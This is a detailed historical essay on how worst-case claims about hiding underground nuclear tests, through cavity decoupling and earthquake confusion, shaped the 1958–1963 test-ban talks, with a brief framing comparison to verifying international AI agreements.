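# How Worst-Case Evasion Claims Held Up the Nuclear Test Ban, and What AI Agreements Can Learn

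## What a test ban was meant to stop, and how it would be monitored

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to stop setting off nuclear explosions. Between 1958 and 1963, the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom all appeared to want a ban on every kind of test. Critics, most of them American, objected that the Soviet Union could keep testing underground without being caught. Critics of international AI agreements now make the same objection, that a state could train or run a forbidden system in secret.

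The three governments never got their complete ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty), largely blame a general belief that instruments could not adequately monitor underground explosions. Monitoring means collecting data about what a party to an agreement is doing, while verification means judging, from those data and other evidence, whether the party is complying. Instruments can do most of the monitoring, but verification also requires deciding how much doubt to accept, and no government had decided that in 1958.

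### Fallout and the arms race

Public pressure for a ban came from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion in the open air scatters downwind. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, called Bravo, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. The energy of a nuclear explosion, called its yield, is usually given in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons of TNT equivalent. Bravo's yield was 15,000 kt. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. They also cite an American government study, completed in 2001, that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. At the time scientists disagreed sharply about the danger. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that continued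 testing would cause more cancers, while the physicist Edward Teller, a leading promoter of the hydrogen bomb, thought cigarettes were far more dangerous.

Governments had other reasons to consider a ban. President Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a halt to testing as a way to repair the country's image. Some of his scientific advisers argued that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that further testing by both sides would only let the Soviet Union catch up. A ban might also make it harder for new countries to acquire the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the United States needed tests to keep its lead. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large test series,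 the Soviet Union increased the pressure for a ban by announcing that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did.

### Why underground tests were the hard case

An explosion in the open air sends out a pressure wave and a radio pulse, and its debris drifts across borders, where aircraft and ground stations can collect it. Sound from even a small explosion in the ocean carries for thousands of kilometres. Testing deep underground removes nearly all of these signs of a test.

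The United States began testing underground because of fallout. Test managers in Nevada had lost up to three weeks at a time waiting for safe winds. On 19 September 1957 they fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device and the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products stayed entirely below ground. Containing the debris protected people downwind, but it also deprived monitors of the one kind of evidence that nobody could dispute. Investigators knew exactly where Rainier had exploded and still needed more than two months to find any of its debris, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and on interviews with participants.

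That left seismic waves, the vibrations that an earthquake or explosion sends through the ground. Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion anyone in the West could study before the 1958 talks, and its designers had not planned it to test detection.

### Reading a seismic signal

Wind, surf and traffic constantly shake the ground, and seismologists call this background motion noise. They detect an event when its waves stand out above the noise at a station. The fastest waves, called P-waves, arrive first and travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists can work out where the event happened by comparing when its P-waves arrived at several stations.

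Before doing so they must decide which signals belong together, and the Rainier explosion shows how hard that could be. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to about 3,700 km, based on a recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan station's record for that day contains many wiggles of similar size. Worldwide, about ten earthquakes a day make waves comparable to Rainier's. An analyst without advance notice of the test might well have overlooked its signal.

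Seismic magnitude measures the size of an event on a logarithmic scale, where each additional unit means ground motion ten times as large. Estimating an explosion's yield from its magnitude also requires an assumption about the rock, because quite different yields can produce the same magnitude in different rock. In the early 1960s American officials equated magnitude 4.0 with an explosion of about 2 kt in tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kt. Jacobson and Stein report that by 1962 American scientists had found that an explosion in alluvium, which is loose sediment, gave a signal about seven times smaller than the same explosion would give in tuff and 14 times smaller than in granite.

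The main difficulty was identification, which meant telling an explosion from an earthquake. In 1958 Western scientists trusted only one method for this, known as first motion. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, compressing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first movement at even one station rules out an explosion.

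Upward first movement at every station does not prove that an event was an explosion. It may have been an earthquake whose downward signals went to places without a station or were too weak to distinguish from background noise. The method could therefore identify some events as earthquakes, but it could not determine what the rest were. It also required a strong signal, because the first movement is often the faintest part of the record, so the smallest event a network could identify was always larger than the smallest it could detect. Anyone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by swapping a few wires in a seismometer, which is why Western scientists refused to rely on stations run only by the country under suspicion.

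### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a group under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a ban and what the country would lose by accepting one. The members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and none was a seismologist.

The panel's report to the National Security Council, dated March 1958 and now partly declassified, called for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access to suspicious sites for mobile inspection teams, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. The panel expected about 2,500 earth disturbances a year in those countries above a certain size, which is still redacted. About 45 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could identify 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, leaving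 about 300 unexplained. Above a second, larger size, about 35 a year would remain unexplained.

The panel's members recorded that they had not agreed on whether a halt in testing would give the United States a net military advantage. Later accounts make the panel sound more confident. Richards and Zavales credit it with a system of 24 stations in the Soviet Union and a finding that the risks of a ban were small. Not the panel but the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists that included Bethe, later advised Eisenhower that the country could risk a halt once it had finished its 1958 tests.

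The panel disagreed about how much monitoring a ban needed. The CIA's member argued that a much smaller network, backed by inspection teams, would miss some very small underground tests but still deter the Soviet Union from any significant secret programme, because several tests would multiply the risk of exposure. On this view, a ban needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. The alternative is to require a system that detects every test, a standard the panel's proposed system would not meet, since the panel had already conceded that it would miss small underground explosions. The National Security Council spent forty-five minutes on the report, about five of them on detection.

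### Three networks at Geneva

Eisenhower had meanwhile proposed that technical experts from both sides meet, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, unexpectedly agreed. But the two governments disagreed about the meeting's purpose. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) described the talks as "without commitment" on how a test halt would relate to other disarmament measures, while the Soviet side wanted a promise that a successful conference would lead to a ban.

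The Conference of Experts ran in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western panel, and the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Eastern one, which also included a senior Soviet diplomat. The Western scientists had almost no political instructions. Nobody in Washington had told them how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate, although the size of any monitoring network depended on this. The two sides proposed three designs for the network.

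| Design | Control posts worldwide | Basis for spacing the posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Range of acoustic detection in the air | Identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt (a Western estimate) |
| American calculation, by Harold Brown and Richard Latter | About 650 | Clear first motion at five stations | Identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kt |
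| Compromise, from the British physicist William Penney | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | First motion, for larger explosions | Clears about 90% of continental earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, few at 1 kt |

The American and British designs used the same seismology. Raising the detection target from 1 kt to 5 kt cut the number of posts by about three quarters. Fisk spent the following days trying to learn whether Washington could accept the compromise, but got no assurance. The two panels adopted it anyway on 11 August.

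Herbert Scoville, the CIA scientist on the Bethe panel, also advised the Western delegation, and he described the bargaining in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could evade, but Scoville wrote that those who discussed the matter had changed their minds by the end. The Soviet experts had accepted 15 to 20 foreign-designed posts on their soil, each with a staff of 30 or more. They had also pressed for a system that worked down to 1 kt, which a country planning to cheat had no reason to want, but this is weaker evidence than their acceptance of the posts because the network they first proposed would have identified hardly any explosions of that size.

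### Inspections, and the complaint about evasion

Even if the Geneva network worked as designed, the experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, equivalent to 5 kt or more, that its posts could not distinguish from explosions. Only an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place of a suspicious event, could settle such cases. The posts would locate an event to within about five miles, leaving inspectors nearly 80 square miles to search for fresh tunnels, disused shafts or signs of heavy transport. To prove a violation, they might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

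In the UN's *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), the scientists agreed that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site of an unidentified event. They did not settle who would order an inspection or whether the host could refuse, so the Western and Soviet sides could each read their own position into the word "can". The Western side wanted any unexplained signal above a set size to trigger an inspection automatically, while the Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

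Teller and other critics complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion at all, and that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage". Teller had said much the same of the Bethe panel. The claim that evasion had been ignored was overstated. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which accompanied the panel's report, lists among the appendices a paper by Brown and Bethe on the concealment and detection of underground tests, and the panel warned that a poor connection between an explosion and the surrounding rock could shrink the signal. At Geneva, Bethe presented a paper meant to prove that nobody could "decouple" an explosion, that is, weaken its seismic signal by design. Other Western scientists described ways of shielding an explosion or confusing its identification.

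The critics were right that the experts' analysis was shallow. Jacobson and Stein found that the Soviet delegates belittled the Western presentations and that the agreed report mentioned the remaining doubts only in passing. The calculations were largely theoretical, and Bethe's conclusion about decoupling was overturned the following year. Yet the experts had declared a "workable and effective" control system feasible on the evidence of a single underground nuclear explosion, and both blocs accepted their report. Eisenhower responded the next day by offering to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year. For the next three years diplomats treated the Geneva figure of 170 to 180 posts, ships included, as fixed.

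### The treaties that followed

Those negotiations and their successors produced four treaties:

- **5 August 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty.** Bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and leaves underground testing legal.
- **3 July 1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty.** Limits American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kt.
- **28 May 1976, Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty.** Sets the same limit for single explosions with a civil purpose, such as excavation, and a limit of 1,500 kt for a group fired together.
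- **24 September 1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.** Bans all nuclear explosions. The date is that of its opening for signature; it has not entered into force.

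## The claim that a cavity could muffle an explosion, and what tests measured

At Geneva in 1958, Hans Bethe argued that nobody could deliberately weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion. A few months later Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, calculated that a tester could do it by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a RAND paper dated 30 March 1959, Latter and three colleagues estimated that a cavity could make the signal up to 300 times smaller. If they were right, a network would miss all but the very largest tests, according to Richards and Zavales.

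Experiments have since confirmed that a cavity weakens the signal, but the size of the effect took much longer to establish. When the three governments signed the limited ban in August 1963, nobody in the West had measured it with a nuclear explosion. The first such measurement came in December 1966.

### Why a cavity weakens the signal

Testers normally tamp an underground device, meaning they pack it tightly into the rock. A tamped explosion presses on the surrounding rock far harder than the rock can bear. It melts and crushes the nearest rock and pushes the rest outward, and part of that motion travels away as seismic waves. Latter explained to a congressional committee in 1960 that if the device instead explodes in a big enough hole, the pressure that reaches the wall is modest. The rock can withstand it, so the hole hardly expands and the ground around it hardly moves. *Southern Devices*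 (Burke, 2010), a history of the American cavity tests, quotes his testimony at length.

Rock under modest pressure behaves elastically, meaning it gives a little and then springs back. Past its elastic limit it cracks, crushes or flows, and stays deformed. Seismologists call an explosion "fully decoupled" when the rock around the cavity stays within that limit. Most of the energy then goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the cavity. The wall still moves and sends out waves, however, and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Academies study for the US government, warns readers not to take full decoupling to mean zero signal.

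Once a cavity is large enough for the surrounding rock to respond elastically, making it larger leaves the signal at a distant station about the same. Latter called this "a rather curious fact" and traced it to two effects that cancel. A larger cavity passes less energy into the rock, but it sends out longer waves, which the earth transmits over great distances better than short ones. There is therefore a limit to how much decoupling can weaken the signal, and from 1959 on scientists argued about what that limit was and how powerful an explosion could be muffled that much.

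The decoupling factor is the number of times by which a cavity shrinks the signal compared with a tamped explosion of the same yield. Signal strength varies with the rock, so the factor for a given cavity depends partly on which rock is assumed for the tamped explosion. An explosion too powerful for its cavity, which specialists call overdriven, pushes the wall past its elastic limit and is only partly decoupled.

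### The first estimates

In early March 1959 a government panel on seismic monitoring, whose members included Latter and Bethe, examined the idea. Its chairman, the physicist Lloyd Berkner, reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that a suitable chamber could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". The panel meant ten as a minimum, but histories often shorten the phrase to "tenfold" and, as Richards and Zavales do, present it as a more sober figure than Latter's 300. The panel had compared two Nevada tests of roughly equal yield from the autumn of 1958 and found that one had given a signal ten times smaller than the other, although nobody had tried to weaken it. The panel added that a cavity could, in principle, reduce the signal much further.

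It also asked for experiments, because the theory rested on assumptions about rock that nobody had checked. Berkner wrote that chemical explosives could test much of the theory, but that a complete evaluation would probably need nuclear explosions. The United States had suspended nuclear testing the previous autumn, so chemical explosives had to come first.

### Project Cowboy

The first experiment, Project Cowboy, took place in a salt mine in Louisiana. The first charges went off on 17 December 1959 and the series ran until March 1960, according to the shot list in *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey, 1960), a report from one of the laboratories involved. Later works variously date the experiment to 1959, March 1960 and 1961. The journal article that made the results widely known was published in 1961.

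That article, *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, reports eight shots in two spherical cavities and nine tamped shots in the same salt for comparison. On the first night the team fired two 20-pound charges half an hour apart, one tamped and one in a cavity. Later charges weighed up to a ton, and instruments recorded them up to 100 km away.

The project's final report, *Project Cowboy* (Adams and Allen, 1960), states that Latter's theory predicted a factor of 132 for these conditions and that the measurements gave about 100. Latter gave Congress a figure of 120. When the experimenters overdrove the cavities, the factor dropped to about 20 according to the final report, and to 10 and 30 according to the journal article.

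*Concealment of Underground Explosions*, written at Latter's institute, RAND, in March 1960 as the series ended, still gave 300 as the best estimate. This was consistent with the figure of 100 because the two used different baselines. Both were for an explosion in a salt cavity, but 300 was relative to a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff (the Rainier test of 1957), while 100 was relative to a tamped explosion in the same salt. Scientists believed at the time that a tamped explosion was about two and a half times quieter in salt than in tuff, and that difference accounted for most of the gap.

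In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a tamped 3 kt device, in a salt deposit in New Mexico. Richards and Zavales report that its signals were significantly larger than those from Logan, a 5 kt explosion in Nevada tuff three years earlier. Some of the difference came from the ground the waves crossed to reach the stations. Even so, Gnome removed the reason for thinking that explosions in salt produced weak signals even without a cavity, and the increase from 100 to 300 had depended on that assumption.

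Cowboy had a second weakness, which made the measured factor too high. Conventional explosives work less efficiently in a large cavity than when tamped, so part of the drop in signal occurred because the charge delivered less energy. This would not happen with a nuclear device. A 1988 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that early readings of the Cowboy data had put the factor between 100 and 150. After correction for this effect, the same data gave about 70.

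### Project Dribble: Salmon and Sterling

The nuclear experiments were called Project Dribble and were part of Vela, a large American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Planners originally intended to set off six explosions, some tamped and some in cavities. At first the moratorium blocked them, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on safeguards to stop either side from using research explosions to develop weapons. Then the money ran out after some exploratory drilling. When work resumed in September 1962, the planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons.

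Richards and Zavales write that by 1965 the project had spent more than this without starting on the cavity, though they cite a congressional hearing from 1963, so the date is probably too late. They take the episode as a sign of how difficult a decoupled explosion is to carry out, even for a country with no need to hide it. Their reading has some merit, but part of the delay had little to do with decoupling. The chosen salt dome, a plug of salt that had risen towards the surface, lay in Mississippi under timber land owned by a businessman named Frank Tatum. Burke writes that Tatum offered the government a lease in 1960 and, when it refused, a land exchange, which it also refused. Bad weather and technical problems followed. No one in Washington treated the experiment as urgent, either. The National Research Council found it surprising that the United States gave so little priority to nuclear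 tests of decoupling, when opponents of a ban had cited decoupling for fifty years as a main obstacle to verification.

In the end the testers made the cavity in the salt with a nuclear explosion. The device, Salmon, was tamped, had a yield of 5.3 kt and went off on 22 October 1964, according to the US Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022). Burke quotes one account that compares the shock five kilometres away to jumping off a kerb. Homeowners as far away as Hattiesburg later asked the government to pay for cracked plaster.

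On 3 December 1966 the testers fired a second device, Sterling, with a yield of 0.38 kt, inside the cavity that Salmon had left. The US Geological Survey's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes how seismologists compared Sterling's signals with those from Salmon and from a chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby drill hole. This removed the two problems with the Cowboy tests, since the main comparison was between two nuclear explosions in the same salt.

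People two miles from the Sterling test barely felt a bump, but that alone proves little, because Sterling had only about a fourteenth of Salmon's yield. The Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Nuclear Blasts in Mississippi* says that instruments showed a force about 100 times weaker than a tamped explosion of the same size would have produced, a round number common in popular accounts. The National Research Council gives the measured factor as about 72, with an uncertainty of 8. A computer calculation just before the test had predicted about 125.

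In 1990, Denny and Goodman reexamined the Salmon and Sterling records and concluded that Sterling had been nearly fully decoupled, so a larger cavity could not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70. Most specialists had already settled on that figure for explosions in salt. The agreement between Sterling and the corrected Cowboy data gave them some confidence in it, although Sterling remains the only nuclear explosion known to have come close to full decoupling.

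### Azgir and Mill Yard

Sterling was a very small explosion. The only measurement at several kilotons comes from a Soviet test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 the Soviet Union fired a tamped 64 kt device in a salt dome there, and in 1976 it set off a second device, of 8 to 10 kt, in the cavity left by the first. The second yield was more than twenty times Sterling's and too large for the cavity, so the explosion was only partly decoupled.

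The 1971 explosion had a seismic magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 one a magnitude of 4.06, a hundredfold difference in ground motion. Much of that difference came from the smaller yield of the 1976 explosion. After allowing for yield, the seismologist Lynn Sykes found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 12 to 15. Stations across Europe and Asia, and as far away as Canada, recorded the 1976 explosion clearly. The National Research Council cites news reports from the time that analysts promptly recognised it as a nuclear test in a cavity.

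Azgir also showed how poorly calculations fitted to one explosion could predict another, a problem discussed in a 1993 paper subtitled "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" Modellers had adjusted their computer codes to reproduce the factor of 72 measured at Sterling. The same codes then gave 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times what distant stations had recorded. Figures from stations close to the explosion were much less certain, but they were also well below the calculated ones. The likely cause is that salt around a real cavity, particularly one that a nuclear explosion has already shocked, behaves differently from laboratory samples.

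In 1960, RAND had inferred from the overdriven Cowboy shots that the decoupling factor declines "only gradually" once the explosion is too strong for its cavity, and judged that a tester could therefore hide a 20 kt explosion from the Geneva network. The Azgir measurements point to a steep decline. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar view by calculation. It added that an explosion in a cavity that is much too small can even produce a larger signal than a tamped one, because less energy goes into melting rock and more into seismic waves. With such a steep decline, a tester could not easily predict how much a cavity would muffle a partly decoupled explosion.

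The third case, an American test called Mill Yard, is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In 1985 the United States set off a small device in a cavity in tuff, a soft rock, in Nevada and compared it with Diamond Beech, a tamped explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment reported three years later that the factor was again 70, which would have extended the Sterling result from salt to tuff. But its own description of the experiment includes several reasons for caution: the tamped explosion was a hundred times larger than the muffled one and went off in a different place, the cavity was a hemisphere, and the instruments stood close by. The National Research Council, drawing on later analyses, calls the amount of decoupling at Mill Yard uncertain. Two slightly larger explosions in cavities of the same size may also have been muffled, but only by small amounts.

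### Which figures can be compared

Laid out by date, the published factors seem to show a steady retreat from 300 to 12.

| Date and origin | Decoupling factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1959, Albert Latter and colleagues | Up to 300 | Theory: cavity in salt against a tamped explosion in tuff |
| 1959, Berkner Panel | About 10, as a minimum | Two ordinary Nevada tests of similar yield, with theory allowing far more |
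| 1959–60, Project Cowboy | About 100, later corrected to about 70 | Chemical explosions, all in the same salt |
| 1963, Carl Romney's testimony to Congress | 200 | An estimate, made before any American nuclear test in a cavity |
| 1966, calculation before Sterling | About 125 | Computer model of a nuclear explosion in salt |
| 1966, Sterling, 0.38 kt | 72 | Measurement, nearly full decoupling, against Salmon in the same salt |
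| 1976, Azgir, 8 to 10 kt | 12 to 15 | Measurement, partial decoupling, against the 1971 explosion in the same salt dome |

The cleanest comparison is between the 125 predicted for Sterling and the 72 measured. The corrected Cowboy figure is also comparable, because it compares salt with salt. Latter's 300 includes a conversion to tuff, so comparing it with Sterling's 72 does not show that the theory was wrong by a factor of four. The theory's prediction for salt against salt, recorded by Adams and Allen, was 132, a little less than twice the measured value. This is a respectable result for a calculation made before anyone had tried the experiment. The larger error lay in the conversion to tuff, and the converted figure dominated the public argument.

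The factor of 200 that Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave to Congress in March 1963, while it was weighing a complete ban, is harder to defend. Cowboy had ended three years earlier with a measured factor of about 100. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes estimates of 200 and above to simplifying assumptions in the early theory. But the Sterling nuclear test was still more than three years away, so a critic of Romney's number could cite only chemical explosions against it.

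Sterling's decoupling factor of 72 came from an explosion nearly within the elastic limit of its cavity, while Azgir's factor of 12 to 15 came from one well beyond that limit. The Azgir figure therefore does not correct the Sterling figure, and a full account of decoupling needs both.

Confusion between those conditions lies behind what the National Research Council calls the "doubly false" claim that a cavity can make a 70 kt test look like a 1 kt test, and that the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty would then miss it. For a fully decoupled explosion, dividing the yield by the factor gives the size of the tamped explosion it would resemble. The council makes the same calculation when it equates 10 kt with about 150 tons, provided that someone could build the cavity. The first error is to assume that a 70 kt explosion could be fully decoupled. Sterling showed a factor of about 70 at 0.38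 kt, less than a hundredth of that yield, and specialists generally regard the technique as impractical above 10 kt. The second error is to assume that a 1 kt signal would go undetected. The International Monitoring System, the worldwide network of stations set up under the treaty, can detect a signal of that size with confidence, so it would still detect a 70 kt test disguised in this way.

### Why the factor falls at high frequencies

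All of these factors apply to slow vibrations. An explosion shakes the ground at many frequencies at once, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A cavity muffles the fast vibrations much less than the slow ones.

A cavity muffles high frequencies less than low ones because of how the signal's strength varies with frequency. The strength is roughly constant from the lowest frequencies up to the corner frequency, and above that it falls. An explosion in a cavity resembles a much smaller event, so its corner frequency is higher than that of the same explosion when tamped. In a calculation for 10 kt that the National Research Council reproduces, the corner frequency is 2 Hz for the tamped explosion and 12.5 Hz for the muffled one. Between those two frequencies, the tamped signal weakens while the muffled one stays roughly constant, so the gap between them narrows. The decoupling factor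 in this example is about 70 at low frequencies and about 15 at 10 Hz.

The Salmon and Sterling tests support this. When the Office of Technology Assessment scaled their records to represent 1 kt explosions, the factor began to drop at 6 to 8 Hz and fell to about 7 at 20 Hz. The Office considered this result less certain than the low-frequency figure because the instruments that recorded Salmon were unreliable above 20 Hz.

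For a time the Sterling data also appeared to contradict the theory on this point. The original analysis placed Sterling's corner frequency near 10 Hz, a quarter of what the simplest version of the theory predicted. *Sterling revisited*, a later study of the same records, concluded that the discrepancy arose because the original analysis had not properly allowed for background noise, and found the experiment "in near perfect agreement with theory". That agreement concerns how the signal varied with frequency and does not support the earlier prediction of 125. The corner frequency matters to monitors because the higher it is, the more a muffled explosion keeps of the fast vibrations by which they might detect it.

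Fast vibrations die out with distance, so whether they can be used depends on where the instruments are. Richards and Zavales put the typical frequency of P-waves at distant stations between 0.5 and 5 Hz, and for a small explosion nearly the whole decoupling factor applies in that range. Closer stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz where the rock carries waves efficiently, as it does under most of Russia. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed 15 control posts on its own territory, but the 1963 treaty provided for none. For decades afterwards the United States monitored Soviet underground testing mainly from far away, at the frequencies where a cavity muffles an explosion best.

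## How uncertain earthquake numbers made the problem look larger

Even without a cavity, a secret test might escape notice if monitors mistook it for an earthquake. The risk depends on how many earthquakes look like explosions. In early 1959, shortly before Latter published his cavity calculation, American scientists raised their estimate of that number about thirtyfold. Later research reduced the estimate to almost zero.

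### Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before its testing moratorium began, the United States carried out 37 weapons and safety tests in Nevada, called Hardtack II. Historians count seven or eight of them as underground explosions. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) reports that five produced significant seismic waves. According to Richards and Zavales, only two, Logan and Blanca, gave data good enough to judge a monitoring network. Logan yielded 5 kt, and Blanca yielded 19 kt by their account or 22 kt by Barth's. Worldwide estimates were now based on these two explosions and Rainier, all three fired in the same kind of rock at the same test site.

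The President's Science Advisory Committee summarised the first results in a paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which records a meeting planned for 30 December 1958. The signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier data. The Geneva experts had relied on the first movement of the ground to pick out earthquakes, but at stations more than 2,000 km away this movement was also a smaller part of the signal.

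Seismologists then lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because its seven best stations now seemed to have recorded unusually large waves. Both figures had an uncertainty of 0.4, about twice the size of the correction. They also decided that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice, before an analyst could trust its direction.

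A working group concluded that what the Geneva experts had said about earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The officials who drew up the meeting's agenda called the data behind this conclusion "admittedly inadequate". James Fisk, who had led the Western experts at Geneva, told the meeting that the new explosions had significantly changed the estimate of what the network could identify, but had hardly changed the estimate of what it could detect. He added that further tests might move the estimates up or down.

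### Romney's testimony

A few weeks later Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that the new data implied 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for explosions of 5 kt or more, up from the Geneva experts' estimate of 20 to 100. He expected 100 to 500 of these earthquakes to be in the Soviet Union and China. In 1996, Richards and Zavales compared this testimony with the values that seismologists had since accepted.

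| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide, magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, with a sparser network |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could pass for a 5 kt explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

The last row is a little unfair to Romney, because the later value depends on a method of identification that nobody had working in 1959. The earthquake count was more clearly a mistake. American scientists had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. In 1962 they used newer and better records to reduce these estimates to about 40 and 170.

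The Soviet counts also show why small errors in magnitude mattered so much. Lowering the cut-off by three quarters of a unit multiplied the number of earthquakes included by six on the old figures and by four on the new ones. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each full unit down the scale.

### What yield produces magnitude 4.75?

To know which earthquakes could be mistaken for a test of a given yield, Romney also needed a formula linking yield to magnitude. He apparently used m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is base 10. This formula gives a yield of about 19 kt for magnitude 4.75. Two later formulas give much smaller yields for the same magnitude.

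| Formula | Explosions it describes | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Nevada tests of 1957 and 1958, in tuff | 19 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada tests in wet tuff, published by Murphy in 1981 | About 10 kt |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Soviet tests at Balapan in Kazakhstan, published by Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine in 1992 | 2.5 kt |

The first formula fits the early explosions closely. It gives 4.05 for Rainier, whose revised magnitude was 4.06, and 4.75 for a 19 kt Blanca, which the Americans measured at 4.8. But a line through so few points can easily have the wrong slope, and after two more decades of testing at the same site, the estimated yield for magnitude 4.75 was roughly half as large.

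The further drop to 2.5 kt comes from the change of location. Magnitude depends on the rock around the explosion and on how much the rock along the path weakens the wave. An explosion at Balapan, in Kazakhstan, needed only about a quarter of the yield to produce the same magnitude as one in Nevada. American scientists were using Nevada rock to estimate what the Soviet Union could hide in Kazakhstan.

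The choice of formula changes the earthquake count. A 5 kt explosion has magnitude 4.37 by the first formula and 4.97 by the third, and there are about a quarter as many earthquakes to confuse it with at the higher magnitude. Romney's worldwide count was also more than two and a half times too high. Together, the two corrections cut the number of comparable earthquakes roughly tenfold, even without any improvement in identification.

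An early hint of the regional difference came on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They reported seismic waves as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Richards and Zavales consider this plausible, since they would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of around 4.5. Albert Latter rejected the report at the time because the Soviet side had supplied no confirming details. Misjudged Soviet yields remained a problem for decades. In 1987 Evernden and Marsh blamed these misjudgments for false accusations that the Soviet Union had broken the 150 kt limit.

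### Two readings of the same explosions

Soviet and American seismologists argued over the Hardtack II recordings at a technical meeting in Geneva in late 1959. The Americans fitted the line M = 3.65 + log Y (not the line Richards and Zavales attribute to Romney), while the Soviet side fitted M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y. A 1 kt explosion therefore had magnitude 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a 1 kt explosion. According to Barth, the Americans now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviet delegation put it first at 7,400 and then at 3,000.

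Much of the disagreement was over which stations to count. Seismic waves slow down and spread out in a layer deep in the upper mantle, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, in what seismologists call the shadow zone, record it weakly. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km away, along with two in southern California whose readings were unusually low, and got a magnitude of 5.1 for Blanca. The Americans kept every reading and got 4.8. John Tukey, a mathematician in the American delegation, said that most statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Neither side had many readings to average, because fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

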